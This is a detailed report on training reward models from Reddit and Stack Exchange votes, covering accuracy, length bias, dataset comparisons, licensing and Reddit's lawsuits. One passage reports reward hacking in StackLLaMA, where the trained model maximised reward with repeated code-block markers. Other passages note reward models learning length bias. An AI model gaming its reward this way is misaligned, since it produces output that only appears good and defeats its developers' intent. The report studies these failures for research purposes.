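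SteamSHP was also trained on the elicited labels in HH-RLHF. The two datasets contained about 392,000 training examples, roughly 43,000 of them from HH-RLHF. Stanford used only 125,000, as ATYUN also reports, and applied its recommended limits on score ratio and pairs per post to SHP but not to HH-RLHF. Elicited labels may therefore make up about a third of the training data. About 89% of the available test pairs came from SHP, so the 72.8% still mainly measures how well the model predicts votes.

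Stanford reports that a model trained on all of SHP is between 65% and 80% accurate on individual subreddits. It warns, without giving a figure, that a model trained on one subreddit, such as r/AskCulinary, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as r/AskCarGuys. A developer who wants a general reward model therefore needs votes from many communities.

### StackLLaMA

In its tutorial, Hugging Face trained a reward model on 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs, then used it in a full RLHF run to produce StackLLaMA (2023), a version of Meta's LLaMA that answers questions in the style of Stack Exchange. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains that the team used a reward model because having people rate new answers after every round of training would be expensive.

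The language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *StackLlama*, the team's account of the project, describes many failed runs and sudden jumps in reward. The text behind one such jump consisted mostly of repeated sets of the three backticks that mark a block of code. Stack Exchange answers with code usually rank high, and the reward model had learned this pattern. To limit such behavior, the team kept an unchanged copy of the language model and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the trained model's output strayed too far from the copy's.

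Among answers written by people, a code block is a reasonable sign of quality. Hardly anyone posts an answer containing only code markers, so the votes contained no evidence that such an answer is worthless. Elicited labels can also lack this evidence at first, but a developer can show the new outputs to labelers and add their judgments to the next round of training.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed Hugging Face's method and trained a reward model that was right on 70% of Stack Exchange pairs. StackLLaMA's own reward model was right on only 56.1% of pairs in WebGPT, a dataset of people's choices between answers from an OpenAI system that searched the web. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right on 56.7% of those pairs.

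### What an accuracy figure can show

SteamSHP's 72.8% and the other model's 70% are not evidence that Reddit votes are better training data than Stack Exchange votes, because each model predicted its own kind of votes and some datasets have easier pairs. Singhal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three datasets and tested each version on pairs from its own dataset.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | Accuracy after training on length-balanced pairs |
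| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | People who compared two answers | 61.5% | 55.7% | 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange | Votes | 70.0% | 59.6% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | Automatic; a model wrote one good and one bad reply on purpose | 80.0% | 63.1% | 73.1% |

RLCD has the highest accuracy because its losing replies are deliberately bad. Its labels aren't necessarily more useful for training a chatbot than those in the other two sets.

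Accuracy also has a limit below 100%, often called the noise ceiling, because some labels are arbitrary. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an earlier project in which two labelers agreed on 73% of pairs. If every pair is equally hard, each labeler makes the more common choice about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a perfect model would match one labeler's choices equally often. If some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips, the ceiling is 73%. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which of these is closer to the truth.

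Nobody can measure SHP's ceiling this way, because a thread can't be rerun with new voters. Stoddard's study of links suggested that score alone mislabels roughly 20% to 31% of random pairs. If SHP had random errors at the same rate, its ceiling would be 69% to 80%, and SteamSHP might already be close to it.

Errors in votes are often systematic, and a model can learn them. If voters overrate confident answers, a model that does the same will match more labels, so higher accuracy on votes doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Stanford recommends reporting accuracy separately for each level of score ratio, which at least shows whether a model fails when the scores are close or when they are far apart.

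### Length

Length is the simplest bias for a reward model to learn. Singhal and colleagues had a language model write eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length. It was 0.72 for the reward model trained on WebGPT's elicited labels, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for the model trained on Stack Exchange votes. The model trained on votes therefore depended on length the least, though still a lot.

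RLHF made the answers longer with all three reward models, on average from 100 to 230 tokens for WebGPT, from 59 to 94 for RLCD and from 203 to 257 for Stack Exchange. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, about 53% of the gain in reward remained for Stack Exchange, 27% for RLCD and 2% for WebGPT. This comparison somewhat favors the votes, because the Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

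Votes fared worse in a cruder test, in which the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. A language model trained this way on Stack Exchange questions beat its starting point in 59% of comparisons, and one trained with the vote-based reward model did so in 58%. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may have favored long answers.

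Balancing the training pairs by length, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked better for votes than for elicited labels. It lowered the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The Stack Exchange model stayed 61.9% accurate, and its rewards no longer rose with length. The language model trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, which the simulated judges preferred 57% of the time to the longer answers from ordinary training. So the reward model could learn something besides length from the votes, but little besides length from the WebGPT labels.

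Singhal and colleagues also added a comparison that votes lack, between relevant and irrelevant answers. They created extra pairs that matched a question's losing answer with the winning answer to a different question, and labeled the losing answer as better. Accuracy on Stack Exchange rose from 70% to 72.6%, the correlation with length fell to 0.37, and the final language model won 58% of comparisons with the ordinary one. Microsoft's DialogRPT team had already used irrelevant comments for the same purpose.

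### One language model, fourteen sets of preferences

To compare datasets fairly, researchers have to train the same model on each and give every version the same tests. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* with Tülu 2, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. They used DPO, which needs no reward model, so the comparison measures how each dataset affects the chatbot's performance, not the accuracy of a reward model trained on it.

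The table shows seven of the 14 sets. The average also covers factual knowledge and reasoning. These seven sets changed both skills little, except that Chatbot Arena improved reasoning by 2.6 points and UltraFeedback improved it by 3.1.

| Training data | Who judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Coding | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting point) | | | 56.6 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
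| SHP-2 | Voters | 500,000 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Voters | 500,000 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Annotators | 9,686 | 56.1 | 43.3 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 60.3 | 46.5 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators | 158,530 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Website visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
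| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

On average, Stack Exchange came sixth of the 14 sets, just behind the two best sets with human annotations. SHP-2 tied for ninth and left the starting model practically unchanged. Both vote-based sets beat the human labels from AlpacaFarm and the two Chatbot Arena sets, so votes aren't always worse than judgments people make on request. The three best sets all had machine-written responses and machine judgments.

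Large gains and losses partly cancel out in the averages. Stack Exchange votes raised truthfulness by almost 11 points but lowered coding by 5.5 points, which is surprising for data from a network known for programming help. Part of the loss could be because the coding tests ran complete programs, while a popular forum answer may contain only the few lines the asker needed.

Much of the benefit from Stack Exchange data came from its quantity. When Ivison and colleagues cut the large sets to 60,908 pairs each, Stack Exchange's gain in truthfulness disappeared and its average score fell to 56.7, slightly below the starting point. HH-RLHF also lost some of its benefit but still averaged 57.8. UltraFeedback averaged 61.0 with the same number of pairs.

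Ivison and colleagues then trained reward models on the smaller sets and used them in ordinary RLHF. The Stack Exchange reward model raised the average to 57.3, and coding recovered to 46.4, a little above the starting point. Coding may have recovered because in RLHF the language model writes its own answers and the reward model only scores them, so training doesn't push the language model directly toward the wording of forum posts. But RLHF also beat DPO with the other datasets, and UltraFeedback's average rose further than Stack Exchange's, to 62.2.

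Ivison and colleagues also trained reward models on a mixture of six datasets, in which Stack Exchange supplied 23% of the pairs. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 61.0 on RewardBench when trained on UltraFeedback alone and 79.8 when trained on the mixture. A 70-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from the mixture. They suspect that noisy Stack Exchange data hurt the larger model on coding questions because it had more capacity to fit the noise. This is only a guess, since the mixture also contained five other datasets.

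### Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange on the same tests

Wang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison between forums. Before choosing Stack Exchange for their large project, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. They also trained one on Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone.

| Source of the votes | Choices by Chatbot Arena users | Questions with known answers | RMB, mostly judged by GPT-4 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
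| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM, for reference | 60.2% | 64.3% | 72.3% | 89.8% | 75.4% |

The reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes did best of the three forum models on every test. It also beat ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, on Chatbot Arena choices and RMB. ArmoRM started from a different language model and was trained on different data, so the comparison with it isn't controlled. It still shows that votes alone can produce a reward model comparable to a respectable one from 2024.

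Most surprisingly, the reward model trained on mathematics votes predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena users as well as the one trained on votes from the whole network, although most of those users weren't asking about mathematics. Perhaps the mathematics model learned signs of a good answer that matter in most subjects, such as whether the answer addresses the question and is coherent.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained models on the three forums and on HelpSteer2, a set of expert annotations, and had each model predict the preferences in the other sets. The Stack Exchange model again transferred best among the forum models.

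Scores also depend on the test. *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts with a better and a worse response, on chat, reasoning and safety. It also used SHP as a test set, which favors models trained on Reddit votes because their training data contains the same kind of pair. Wang and colleagues used only its four main categories, so SHP didn't inflate Reddit's 77%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts from people instead of reusing prompts from other benchmarks. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and their scores correlate strongly with how useful they are in practice. A result like Stack Exchange's 84.4% on the original may therefore overstate how good the model is.

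### Repairing a votes-only model

A team at Microsoft tried to fix the weaknesses of vote data by adding pairs whose winner was known from the way they were made. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* starts from Stack Exchange votes and adds five kinds of pairs:

1. An answer to the question beats an answer to a related question.
2. An answer that ChatGPT wrote with relevant sources beats one it wrote from memory.
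3. A sourced answer beats a version of itself with believable errors added.
4. An answer based on relevant passages beats one based on irrelevant passages.
5. A combination of the two highest-scoring human answers beats an answer with a lower score.

The team checked the pairs with human annotators and dropped those where people chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. Each model trained for the same number of steps, so the models with added pairs didn't get extra training.

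The table shows results for a small model, with 220 million parameters, as it trains on more pairs. In the first test, the model must find the highest-scoring answer to a question in a pool that also includes the question's other answers and about 40 answers to related questions. The model gets 1 if it ranks that answer first, 0.5 if it ranks it second, and so on, and the table gives the average over questions. The last column shows the model's agreement with people's comparisons of machine-written answers to 500 difficult research questions.

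| Training pairs | Finding the top Stack Exchange answer | WebGPT choices | Research questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes only | 0.31 | 51.1% | 38.3% |
| Plus answers to related questions | 0.64 | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Plus sourced and unsourced ChatGPT answers | 0.66 | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| All five kinds | 0.65 | 58.1% | 66.8% |

The votes-only model was right on 38.3% of the research questions, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People chose GPT-4's answer over ChatGPT's 94% of the time, but the model agreed with them on only 28% of those pairs. It also gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. Random noise alone therefore doesn't explain its errors. Something it learned from forum answers made it prefer the worse machine-written answer.

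The first addition, which contained only human text, doubled the model's score for finding the top answer but didn't help with the research questions. Agreement rose above 50% only after the team added machine-written answers. Those pairs also trained the model to reward sources, which may explain part of the gain, because several of the systems that answered the research questions could search the web.

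With all five kinds of pairs, the small model matched human judgments slightly more often than GPT-4 did (66.8% against 65.4%). A 7-billion-parameter version, whose training also used GPT-4's ratings to set how far apart to push two rewards, reached 61.3% on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues got almost exactly the same result by training on WebGPT's own labels, although the two teams tested on different selections of pairs. Here, repaired votes seem to have been about as good as the dataset's own elicited labels.

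### Creative writing

Votes worked well as training data for judging fiction, where there is no correct answer. Fein and colleagues used their strictly filtered pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts to compare trained reward models with language models given only instructions. They used stories posted before 2023 for training and later ones for testing.

| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
| --- | --- |
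| Best reward model trained on the votes, 8 billion parameters | 78% |
| Model trained to write out its reasoning before choosing | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructions only | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, instructions only | 58% |

To give the untrained judges a fair chance, the team wrote six sets of instructions, three of which asked for a prediction of Reddit's votes, and used the most accurate set for each family of models. It also showed each pair in both orders. The test set is balanced for length, so length can't explain the trained model's lead. The untrained judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have closed the five-point gap.

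Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what voters liked. Winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or wordplay, while losing ones felt dry or were hard to follow. Grammatical mistakes rarely separated the two. Qualities like surprise are hard to describe in instructions for labelers, but some readers on r/WritingPrompts look for them without being asked.

The reward model's advantage shrank on machine-written stories. For each of 40 prompts, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Then 46 paid readers compared the two without knowing which was which. They chose the reward model's top pick 57% of the time and the other story 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, so the reward model had learned something useful from the votes. Still, if it had shared the readers' taste, they should have chosen its top pick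 much more often, because they were comparing the best of 64 stories with the worst.

### Noise, human text or a different audience

A vote-trained model could be worse at predicting people's choices between chatbot answers for three reasons. Its labels may be wrong, its training text comes from people instead of models, and the voters may value different things than the people who judge the answers do.

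Random errors in the labels probably can't explain a large gap. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random in four datasets, using models of up to 7 billion parameters, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. They excluded Reddit-derived data because of the site's terms of service, so their results apply to votes only by analogy.

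The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. Suppose the better answer would always win, but a share p of the labels is reversed. The gap between the two rewards that best fits such data is

ln((1 − p) / p)

The reward gap between the better and worse answers is 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.85 when 30% are. The smaller gap makes predictions less confident, but the model still ranks the better answer higher until half the labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved toward 50% while accuracy hardly changed.

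Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones. If 60% of the labels favor the worse answer when it has a code block, the best-fitting reward gap has the wrong sign for all such pairs. The Stack Exchange pairs that Wang and colleagues filtered out seem to include such errors.

Shen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that more pairs will make up for poor labels. Reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset scored higher on RewardBench than those trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Models with at least a billion parameters also learned about as well from randomly chosen pairs as from pairs with clearly different responses, so the variety of human comments may be less of an advantage than it seems.

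The Microsoft results are the best evidence that human text is part of the problem. When the team added machine-written pairs and kept the votes the same, agreement on machine-written answers rose from 34% to 57%. The repeated code markers in StackLLaMA also fit this explanation.

Wang and colleagues' Stack Exchange model predicted Chatbot Arena choices better than ArmoRM did, even though it was trained only on human-written forum posts. It had about 30 times as many parameters as Microsoft's small model, and a larger model may be better at applying what it learned from one kind of writing to another.

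The evidence for a difference in audience is mixed. The model trained on Reddit votes did 7.7 points worse at predicting Chatbot Arena choices than the one trained on Stack Exchange votes. Both sites consist mainly of human writing, so that can't explain the gap. Differences in taste don't explain it well either, because Movva and colleagues found that Reddit and arena voters both like jokes and an informal tone, which should have helped the Reddit model. Reddit's votes may be less reliable, or its questions may give a model fewer chances to learn what a sound answer looks like. The fall from 78% to 57% on stories doesn't settle whether audience is responsible, because both the writers and the judges changed.

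A researcher could separate these causes by collecting new labels for existing pairs. Paid annotators would compare a few thousand SHP comments without seeing the scores, and the researcher would train one reward model on their choices and another on the votes. Because the text would be identical, any difference between the two models would come from the labels. The researcher could then ask regular users of the same subreddits to repeat the task, also without scores, to see how much of that difference comes from taste and how much from the way Reddit collects votes.

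## Licences, API limits and the supply of new votes

Developers can still use the SHP and SHP-2 datasets, but Reddit is now much less open to anyone building a similar one. In 2023, Reddit changed its terms and began charging for access to its data. It now sells that data to AI companies and has sued some that took it without paying. Stack Exchange's posts carry an open licence, but people now ask far fewer questions there, so there is less to vote on.

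### How the license note changed

Reddit users own what they write. Programs request their posts and comments through Reddit's API. When Stanford collected SHP, the API's terms gave only a limited license to copy and display that text, and Stanford had no other agreement with Reddit. Stanford set out its legal position in a note. The version for SHP-2, updated on July 16, 2023, was worded more cautiously than the March 1 version.

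| | SHP, March 2023 | SHP-2, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for collecting Reddit data | Reddit's API terms | A "historical version" of those terms |
| Owner of the comments | The users | The users |
| Training AI models | Not mentioned | Reddit's newer terms give no right to do this without the rights holders' express permission |
| Whether training is legal | Not discussed | Depends on the country; Japan is the example of a place where it is legal |
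| Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit | Mentioned as a source of regular, complete copies | Not mentioned |
| Stack Exchange data | None in the dataset | Creative Commons BY-SA license |

Reddit's license to Stanford was non-transferable and non-sublicensable, so Stanford couldn't pass it on. Downloading SHP therefore doesn't give anyone permission from Reddit or the commenters to use the comments. For most comments, the rights holder is known only by a username, and no developer is going to track down thousands of people to ask for permission.

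Reddit's user agreement lets it license users' posts to other companies, so it can grant permission for many users' posts at once. In Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick accepts that the agreement may cover Reddit's deal with Google, but argues that it gives Reddit no right to sue over copyrights that belong to its users.

### What access costs

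Reddit's API was free for most purposes until July 2023, when the company began charging heavy users 24 cents per 1,000 requests. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated the bill at about $20 million a year and shut the app down. Thousands of subreddits closed temporarily in protest.

A dataset like SHP needs far fewer requests than an app. Stanford looked at up to 7,500 posts in each of 18 subreddits, or at most 135,000 posts. If each post takes one request, and each of the 18,000 top posts takes another to search for similar ones, the total is up to 153,000 requests, which would cost about $37 at Reddit's price. A program that stayed within the free limit of 100 requests a minute could finish in a little over a day.

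The price therefore wouldn't stop anyone from repeating Stanford's work, but the terms might, because they forbid developers to train a model on the data without permission, however few requests it takes to collect. In November 2025, Reddit also replaced self-service sign-up for API access with an approval process.

Researchers lost another source in May 2023, when Reddit cut off Pushshift. Reddit later let Pushshift operate again, but only for approved moderators. Volunteers still share old copies of Pushshift's archive, and some researchers have found ways to get newer data; CommunityBench uses threads from as late as September 2025. Academics can apply to Reddit for access for noncommercial research, but this doesn't include permission to publish the data as a training set. SHP was useful to other people because it was published that way.

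Large AI companies can buy access. Google and OpenAI both made agreements with Reddit in 2024, and Techdirt puts Google's deal at $60 million. Before going public that year, Reddit told investors that its data licensing contracts were worth $203 million in total, over two to three years. Reddit's API returns scores with comments, so these buyers can presumably make vote pairs from recent threads, but they have little reason to publish the pairs.

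### Stack Exchange's open license

People who post on Stack Exchange license their work under Creative Commons BY-SA. Anyone may copy, adapt and sell it on two main conditions: they must credit the author and link to the license (attribution), and they must put any adapted version they publish under the same or a compatible license (share-alike).

A dataset can meet the first condition fairly easily. SHP-2 stores each Stack Exchange author's username and profile address, along with links to the question and the answer. Its license information is less exact, because it links only to version 4.0, which Stack Exchange switched to in May 2018. Stanford's example uses two answers about anonymous peer review from March 31 and April 1, 2017, when version 3.0 applied. The mismatch makes little practical difference, because version 3.0 lets people publish adaptations under a later version.

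The licence's requirements for a model are much less clear. A reward model outputs a number, with no obvious place to credit several million authors. Share-alike would apply only if the trained model counts as an adaptation of the answers, which courts haven't settled. It might count as one because the developer made it from the answers and it may have memorized parts of them. But a reward model contains statistical patterns and normally can't reproduce an answer.

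The license's conditions may not apply to training in some countries because, under its own terms, they don't apply where the law already allows a use without permission. If training is fair use in the United States, a developer there wouldn't need the license to train a model, but would still need it to publish the answers as a dataset.

### The dispute over the data dump

For years, Stack Exchange published a complete copy of its public posts and votes, called the data dump, on the Internet Archive. Users saw this as a guarantee that their work would stay public whatever happened to the company. In 2023, the company quietly stopped the uploads, then resumed them after users objected.

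In July 2024, Stack Exchange moved its data dump to its own sites. To download it, users had to log in and confirm that they wanted the file for projects that didn't include training a large language model. The company reserved the right to refuse future downloads to anyone who passed the file on to train one.

Many users objected that Creative Commons licenses forbid adding such restrictions. The company could answer that it was setting conditions on a download service it had no duty to provide, not on the posts. That answer has some merit, but it means that once one person has the file, the license still lets them share the posts with anyone, including an AI company. Volunteers soon began putting the new dumps back on the Internet Archive.

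Stack Exchange had its own reason to control access, since it was making data deals, announcing one with Google in February 2024 and one with OpenAI in May. It can make these deals because users give it a broader licence than the Creative Commons one when they post. After the OpenAI announcement, some users tried to delete or deface their best answers, and the company reversed the changes and suspended several of the users. Deleting an answer wouldn't have stopped people from using copies in existing datasets, since nobody can revoke a Creative Commons licence from people who follow its terms.

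Stack Exchange is therefore still the better source for a developer who wants votes with clear permission for their use. The older dumps don't require users to promise anything about language models, and they cover the years when the sites were busiest.

### Reddit's case against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on June 4, 2025, over the use of Reddit posts to train the chatbot Claude. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) cites Anthropic's 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, which describes making training pairs from Reddit upvotes.

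The paper is good evidence that Anthropic collected Reddit comments and used their votes. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because it describes research models from before Claude's release. Reddit also relies on Claude's statement that it was trained on Reddit data, but a chatbot's statements about its training can easily be wrong.

In July 2024, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had blocked its web crawler from Reddit since mid-May. Reddit says it logged more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the following months.

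Reddit made five claims, all under state law. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims, which belong there. Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to copyright. A claim survives if it requires proof of something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

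Judge Trina Thompson agreed with Anthropic on the first part of the test but with Reddit on the second. The table combines Reddit's allegations with the judge's reasons, based on Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

| Claim | What Reddit alleges | What makes it more than a copyright claim |
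| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | Anthropic accepted the user agreement by using the site, then broke its ban on commercial scraping | The agreement limits how people may access the site and protects its equipment |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic took for free what its competitors pay for | Anthropic allegedly bypassed safeguards and misrepresented what it was doing |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) | Anthropic's bots used Reddit's servers without permission | The same reasons as for unjust enrichment |
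| Interference with contract | Anthropic kept Reddit from honoring its privacy promises to users | Users' privacy is a separate matter from copying |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic trespassed, interfered with contracts and falsely said it had stopped scraping | Reddit must prove wrongdoing other than copying |

The judge sent the case back to state court in an order signed on March 28, 2026, and entered on March 30. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that the order decides where the case will be heard, not who wins. Parts of it read like a verdict, such as the judge's statement that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was working from Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain".

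### Why Reddit avoided copyright

In a copyright case, the plaintiff normally has to own the copyright or hold an exclusive license to it. The defendant can then argue fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission. PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training* reports that some judges have accepted fair use for AI training, while others have rejected it for pirated material.

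In a contract case, the court has to decide whether Anthropic agreed to the terms, whether it broke them, and what harm that caused. Reddit doesn't need to own the posts to win, and fair use is not a defense to breach of contract. Reddit compares the case to stealing books from a bookstore, which is a separate issue from whether a company may train on books it has bought.

Anthropic argued that Reddit had renamed an old kind of claim and that "mere labels" can't change what the suit is really about, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in the article, thought Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove.

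Anthropic's argument is strongest on lost licensing fees, one of the harms Reddit claims, because a copyright owner would make the same complaint. Reddit's argument is stronger on deleted posts, since copyright law has little to do with a site's promise to remove posts its users regret. The complaint about servers depends on numbers that Reddit hasn't yet had to prove. The site had more than 100 million daily users, so 100,000 bot visits over several months could hardly have slowed it down, although the total amount of scraping may have been much larger.

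Reddit wants damages, the profits Anthropic made from the data, and an order against further use. PPC Land reports that Reddit also wants technology built with its content taken off the market, which could include Claude. It is unclear whether such an order would cover a chatbot whose developer used votes only to train a reward model. The votes would have influenced everything the chatbot writes, even if it was never trained directly on a Reddit comment.

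### Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's other major case concerns text taken from Google's search results. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, along with SerpApi and two other companies that collect search results automatically. It alleges that the three collectors opened almost three billion results pages containing its material in two weeks of July 2025.

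None of this required visiting Reddit, so Reddit relied mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work. The technology here is Google's SearchGuard, which uses tests such as CAPTCHAs to block automated visitors.

On July 31, 2026, a federal court in New York let most of the DMCA claims continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives the main arguments:

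- The defendants said that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person may read. The court compared it to a door that uses facial recognition to open for residents but not for other visitors.
- SerpApi said that only copyright owners can sue. The court pointed out that the law gives this right to "any person injured". Reddit also holds the copyright in tens of thousands of posts and comments of its own.
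- SerpApi said that the snippets in search results are too short for copyright. The court found it plausible that at least some were creative enough, since the rule against protecting short phrases concerns things like names and slogans.

Perplexity argued that nobody can be liable for merely buying scraped data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). The court didn't have to accept that Perplexity was only a buyer, because Reddit had plausibly alleged that the company set up and ran the searches itself.

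The court dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were in substance copyright claims. It also dismissed a DMCA claim about technology that prevents copying, because SearchGuard controls access but doesn't restrict what people do once they have it. The court allowed Reddit's claim that the defendants conspired with each other to proceed.

At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Reddit still has to prove them. The case was still going on in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that Reddit had objected because the firm used to represent Reddit.

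### Where the rulings differ

Google brought a similar case against SerpApi in California, but the court dismissed its claims for now. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* explains that Google hadn't plausibly alleged that it ran its system with the copyright owners' authority. The New York judge distinguished that case because Reddit had described specific terms in its contract with Google that require protection against unauthorized access. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies with well-documented licensing deals may be in a stronger position against scrapers. If so, each licence Reddit sells also helps it sue companies that scrape without one.

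The type of barrier matters too. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists pages that bots should avoid but doesn't block them. In December 2025, a judge in another New York case ruled that ignoring this file doesn't break the DMCA's rule on bypassing protection, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). Reddit's move in 2026 toward requiring a login may help it in court, because a login does block access. People who create an account also explicitly accept the user agreement, which makes it harder for them to deny that they made a contract.

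The rulings conflict most directly on unjust enrichment. In both New York cases, the judges held that copyright law overrides this claim. In California, Judge Thompson held that it doesn't, partly because Anthropic had allegedly bypassed technical safeguards. The judge in the SerpApi case also considered bypassing but decided that it didn't make the claim different enough from a copyright claim. Reddit's contract claim against Anthropic is stronger, but Anthropic may still raise copyright preemption as a defense in state court. Reddit's lawyers distinguish that defense from the much rarer kind of preemption that moves a case to federal court.

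None of these courts has decided whether a developer may train a reward model on SHP. The claims in these cases apply poorly to someone who only downloads the dataset, because that person hasn't sent bots to Reddit or defeated a CAPTCHA. The people who wrote the comments could still sue for copyright infringement, and fair use would then be the central question. A company that wants to sell a product has more to lose than a student comparing training methods.

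### Deleted posts

Reddit requires companies that license its data to respect deletions. When a user deletes a comment, a service called the Compliance API notifies the licensees so that they can delete their copies. Reddit argues that Anthropic, without such an agreement, may keep things that people wrote in a vulnerable moment and later removed.

SHP has the same problem. Stanford left out comments by users who had already deleted their accounts, but downloaded copies keep comments that are deleted later. This matters more in subreddits like r/legaladvice, r/askhr and r/askdocs, where people describe legal trouble, conflicts at work and medical symptoms. Those three supply 39,837 of SHP's pairs, about a tenth of the total.

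SHP includes an ID for every post and comment, so a developer with API access could look up each one and drop the pairs whose text is no longer on Reddit. Removing the influence of that text from a model already trained on it is much harder, and usually means training the model again.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Exchange's licence would allow a new dataset, but the supply of new votes is shrinking. Users posted roughly 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow in the mid-2010s and about 100,000 in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In December 2025, they posted fewer than 5,000.

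The decline began before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't be the only cause. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to use, and with mathematics forums, where it was less helpful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to the other sites. Votes per post hardly changed, which suggests that people hadn't stopped asking only the bad questions. It also means that total votes on new posts fell along with the number of posts.

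Five thousand questions a month is 60,000 a year. Many would produce no preference pair, but even if every question produced one, it would take 250 years to collect the 15 million pairs that Wang and colleagues took from the whole network.

Old votes keep some value, but they don't cover software that appeared after people stopped voting. A reward model trained on the archive will have learned from thousands of judgments about JavaScript libraries from 2014 and very few about a library from 2026.

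Stack Overflow has tried to increase activity by letting newcomers vote without first earning the right and by allowing questions about opinions. Both changes may help the site, but they also alter what its votes measure. A developer who mixes votes from 2015 and 2026 would be combining the judgments of users who had earned the right to vote with those of newcomers.

### Machine-written text on Reddit

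Reddit has plenty of new comments, but researchers can no longer assume that people wrote them. Zhen Sun and colleagues ran a detector on posts from several sites and classified 1.31% of Reddit text from January 2022 as machine-written, compared with 2.45% from October 2024. On Quora, the share rose from about 2% to 39%.

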